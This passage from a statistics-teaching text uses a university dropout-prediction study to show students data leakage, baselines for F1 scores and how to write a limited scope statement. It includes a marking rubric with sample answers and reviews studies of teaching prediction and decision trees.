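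Paz's figures confirm this. None of the students still enrolled dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the others. Splitting the data did not prevent the leak, as was also the case with the Boston hospital's billing codes.

Paz removed both variables, and F1 fell to 0.941. Many students will stop here, thinking the model is now sound. The teacher can ask them to keep looking, because the published results contain further clues.

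The new score of 0.94 needs a baseline. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 58% of the students dropped out, so flagging every student would have a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.74. The model is much better than that, but its score is less impressive than it first looks.

Students can also calculate how well the removed enrolment variable predicts on its own. Flagging everyone who was no longer enrolled has a precision of 0.893 and a recall of 1, so F1 is again 0.94. It is suspicious that the corrected model, using information from three semesters, does as well as a rule that uses information from the future, though this may be a coincidence.

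The most important variable in the corrected model is the date of the student's last activity. Its importance is 0.207, three times that of the next variable, the date of last re-enrolment. Grade point average ranks 16th, at 0.019. Paz states that all the variables stop at the third semester. If these dates do too, they are legitimate, but someone should check the raw records, because dates that include later activity would reveal who stayed, and the model would still have a leak.

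A careful student may notice two more oddities. Paz reports that adding variables about the curriculum's structure left the scores unchanged, but both models have 39 variables, so the new ones may never have been added. Paz also reports 16 test groups, but there were only 15 entry years and the smallest were merged, so there can't have been that many.

This exercise shows students the mistake of assuming a leak is fixed because the score is no longer perfect. Paz deserves credit for publishing the error, which lets others learn from it.

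### Writing and marking a scope statement

Students now write a scope statement of up to 200 words for the dropout study, like the one for the clinic archive. The American Statistical Association wants students to present results as evidence, not definitive proof. The rubric below is a suggested way to mark this, and nobody has tested it yet. Each row is worth up to two points, with one for a partial answer.

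| | Two points | No points |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Names the people, place, period and recorded outcome | "Students" |
| Origin | Says how the cases got into the data and who may be missing | Nothing about this |
| Test | Says what was held out and which new cases it resembles | "The model was validated" |
| Score | Names the right measure and gives a baseline | A number alone, or the wrong measure |
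| Limits | Names a use the result doesn't cover, with a reason | A caution that fits any study |
| Next check | Says what a user should test, and on which cases | "More research is needed" |

A weak answer might read:

> Our model predicts which students will drop out with 94% accuracy. We tested it on students it had never seen, so universities can use it to find students who need help. As with any study, the results may not generalise.

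This gets one point out of 12, for mentioning that the test used unseen students. The 94% is an F1 score, not an accuracy, and the last sentence would fit any study.

A strong answer might read:

Paz's model predicts who will leave one civil engineering programme in Argentina without graduating, using university records of 1,343 students from 15 entry years. The records cover only students with complete data for three semesters, so they may leave out people who quit earlier. Paz tested the model on each entry year after fitting it to the others. The average F1 was 0.94, compared with about 0.74 for flagging every student. In nearly every test, the training data included later years, so the score doesn't show how well the model would predict the next year's students. The score may also be too high, because the most important variable is a date that could fall after the third semester. The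 university should check that date, refit the model to past years and test it on the next year's students. Paz did not test whether extra help would keep flagged students enrolled.

This gets full marks. Two teachers should mark a few answers independently and compare their points, because they may disagree about what counts as a partial answer.

Students can also mark Paz's account of the study's limits. It does well on the limits row. For example, Paz warns that data on who shares classes might be more useful in programmes where students choose more of their courses, because friends can then enrol together. But Paz doesn't mention the date of last activity or the use of later years for training.

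### What studies of learning have measured

The best evidence on contests comes from Polak and Cook, who randomly assigned 61 students in a postgraduate course at the University of Melbourne to a contest on predicting house prices (regression) or one on detecting spam (classification). They then divided each student's percentage on the exam questions about a topic by the student's percentage on the whole exam. The median ratio was higher for the topic of the student's own contest, and the differences were statistically significant.

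Because the assignment was random, the contests probably caused the difference among these students. But the ratio doesn't show that they learned more overall. A student who scores 80% on regression and 70% on the whole exam has a ratio of 1.14. If the contest took time away from other topics, the same student might score 80% and 65%, and the ratio would rise to 1.23 without any improvement in regression.

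Polak and Cook found similar results at Monash University, where 34 postgraduates took part in a contest and 141 undergraduates did not. That comparison is weaker because the groups were not randomly assigned. In both courses, students who submitted more predictions did better in the contest, but the link with their exam results was weak. Evidence from other contests is often weaker still. *Acoustic Scene Classification* (2018), for example, evaluates a compulsory contest in a graduate course by students' satisfaction ratings and comments.

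Research shows that quite young students can build decision trees. Fleischer, Podworny and Biehler (2024), in *Teaching and Learning to Construct Data-Based Decision Trees Using Data Cards*, report that middle school students can learn to classify foods as recommendable or not. Podworny, Biehler and Fleischer (2025), in *Young students' engagement with data to create decision trees*, studied sixth graders doing a similar task and interviewed students afterwards about their strategies. In *Data, Trees, and Forests* (2023), a school teaching plan, students devise rules for telling which cartoon monkeys bite, then calculate how well their trees do on test data.

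Older students sometimes rely on what they already believe instead of the data. In *Exploring students' constructions of data-based decision trees after an introductory teaching unit*, Fleischer and Biehler (2025) interviewed high school students and found that most of the students' work matched what the unit had taught, but some of their reasoning relied on context. Hiding what the variables meant seemed to help them reason from the data. This could be useful for teaching students to build a tree, but it would defeat the purpose of the dropout exercise, where they must know what a variable means to see that it comes too late.

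In *Informal approaches to predictive modeling*, Fleischer and Biehler (2026) gave secondary students an open-ended task and analysed their decision trees and spoken explanations. While exploring the data, the students touched on accuracy and generalisation, ideas that teachers could build on.

The teachers in Zieffler and colleagues' study also had good instincts about overfitting. One pair built a tree with ten rules for 24 cases, then predicted that on new data "we're going to wish we didn't do that". But even in the last session, only one of three groups used the method in the instructions to simplify its tree. Fergusson and Pfannkuch report that their six teachers began to understand training and testing but did not explicitly discuss generalisability. Both studies were small and had no comparison group.

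None of these studies measured whether students limit their claims better afterwards, and no other published study appears to have done so. A teacher with several classes could start to test this by randomly assigning half of them to the street-number exercise and the rest to spend the same time on ordinary cross-validation. A few weeks later, all the students would write a scope statement about an unfamiliar data set, and teachers who didn't know which class each student was in would mark it with the rubric.
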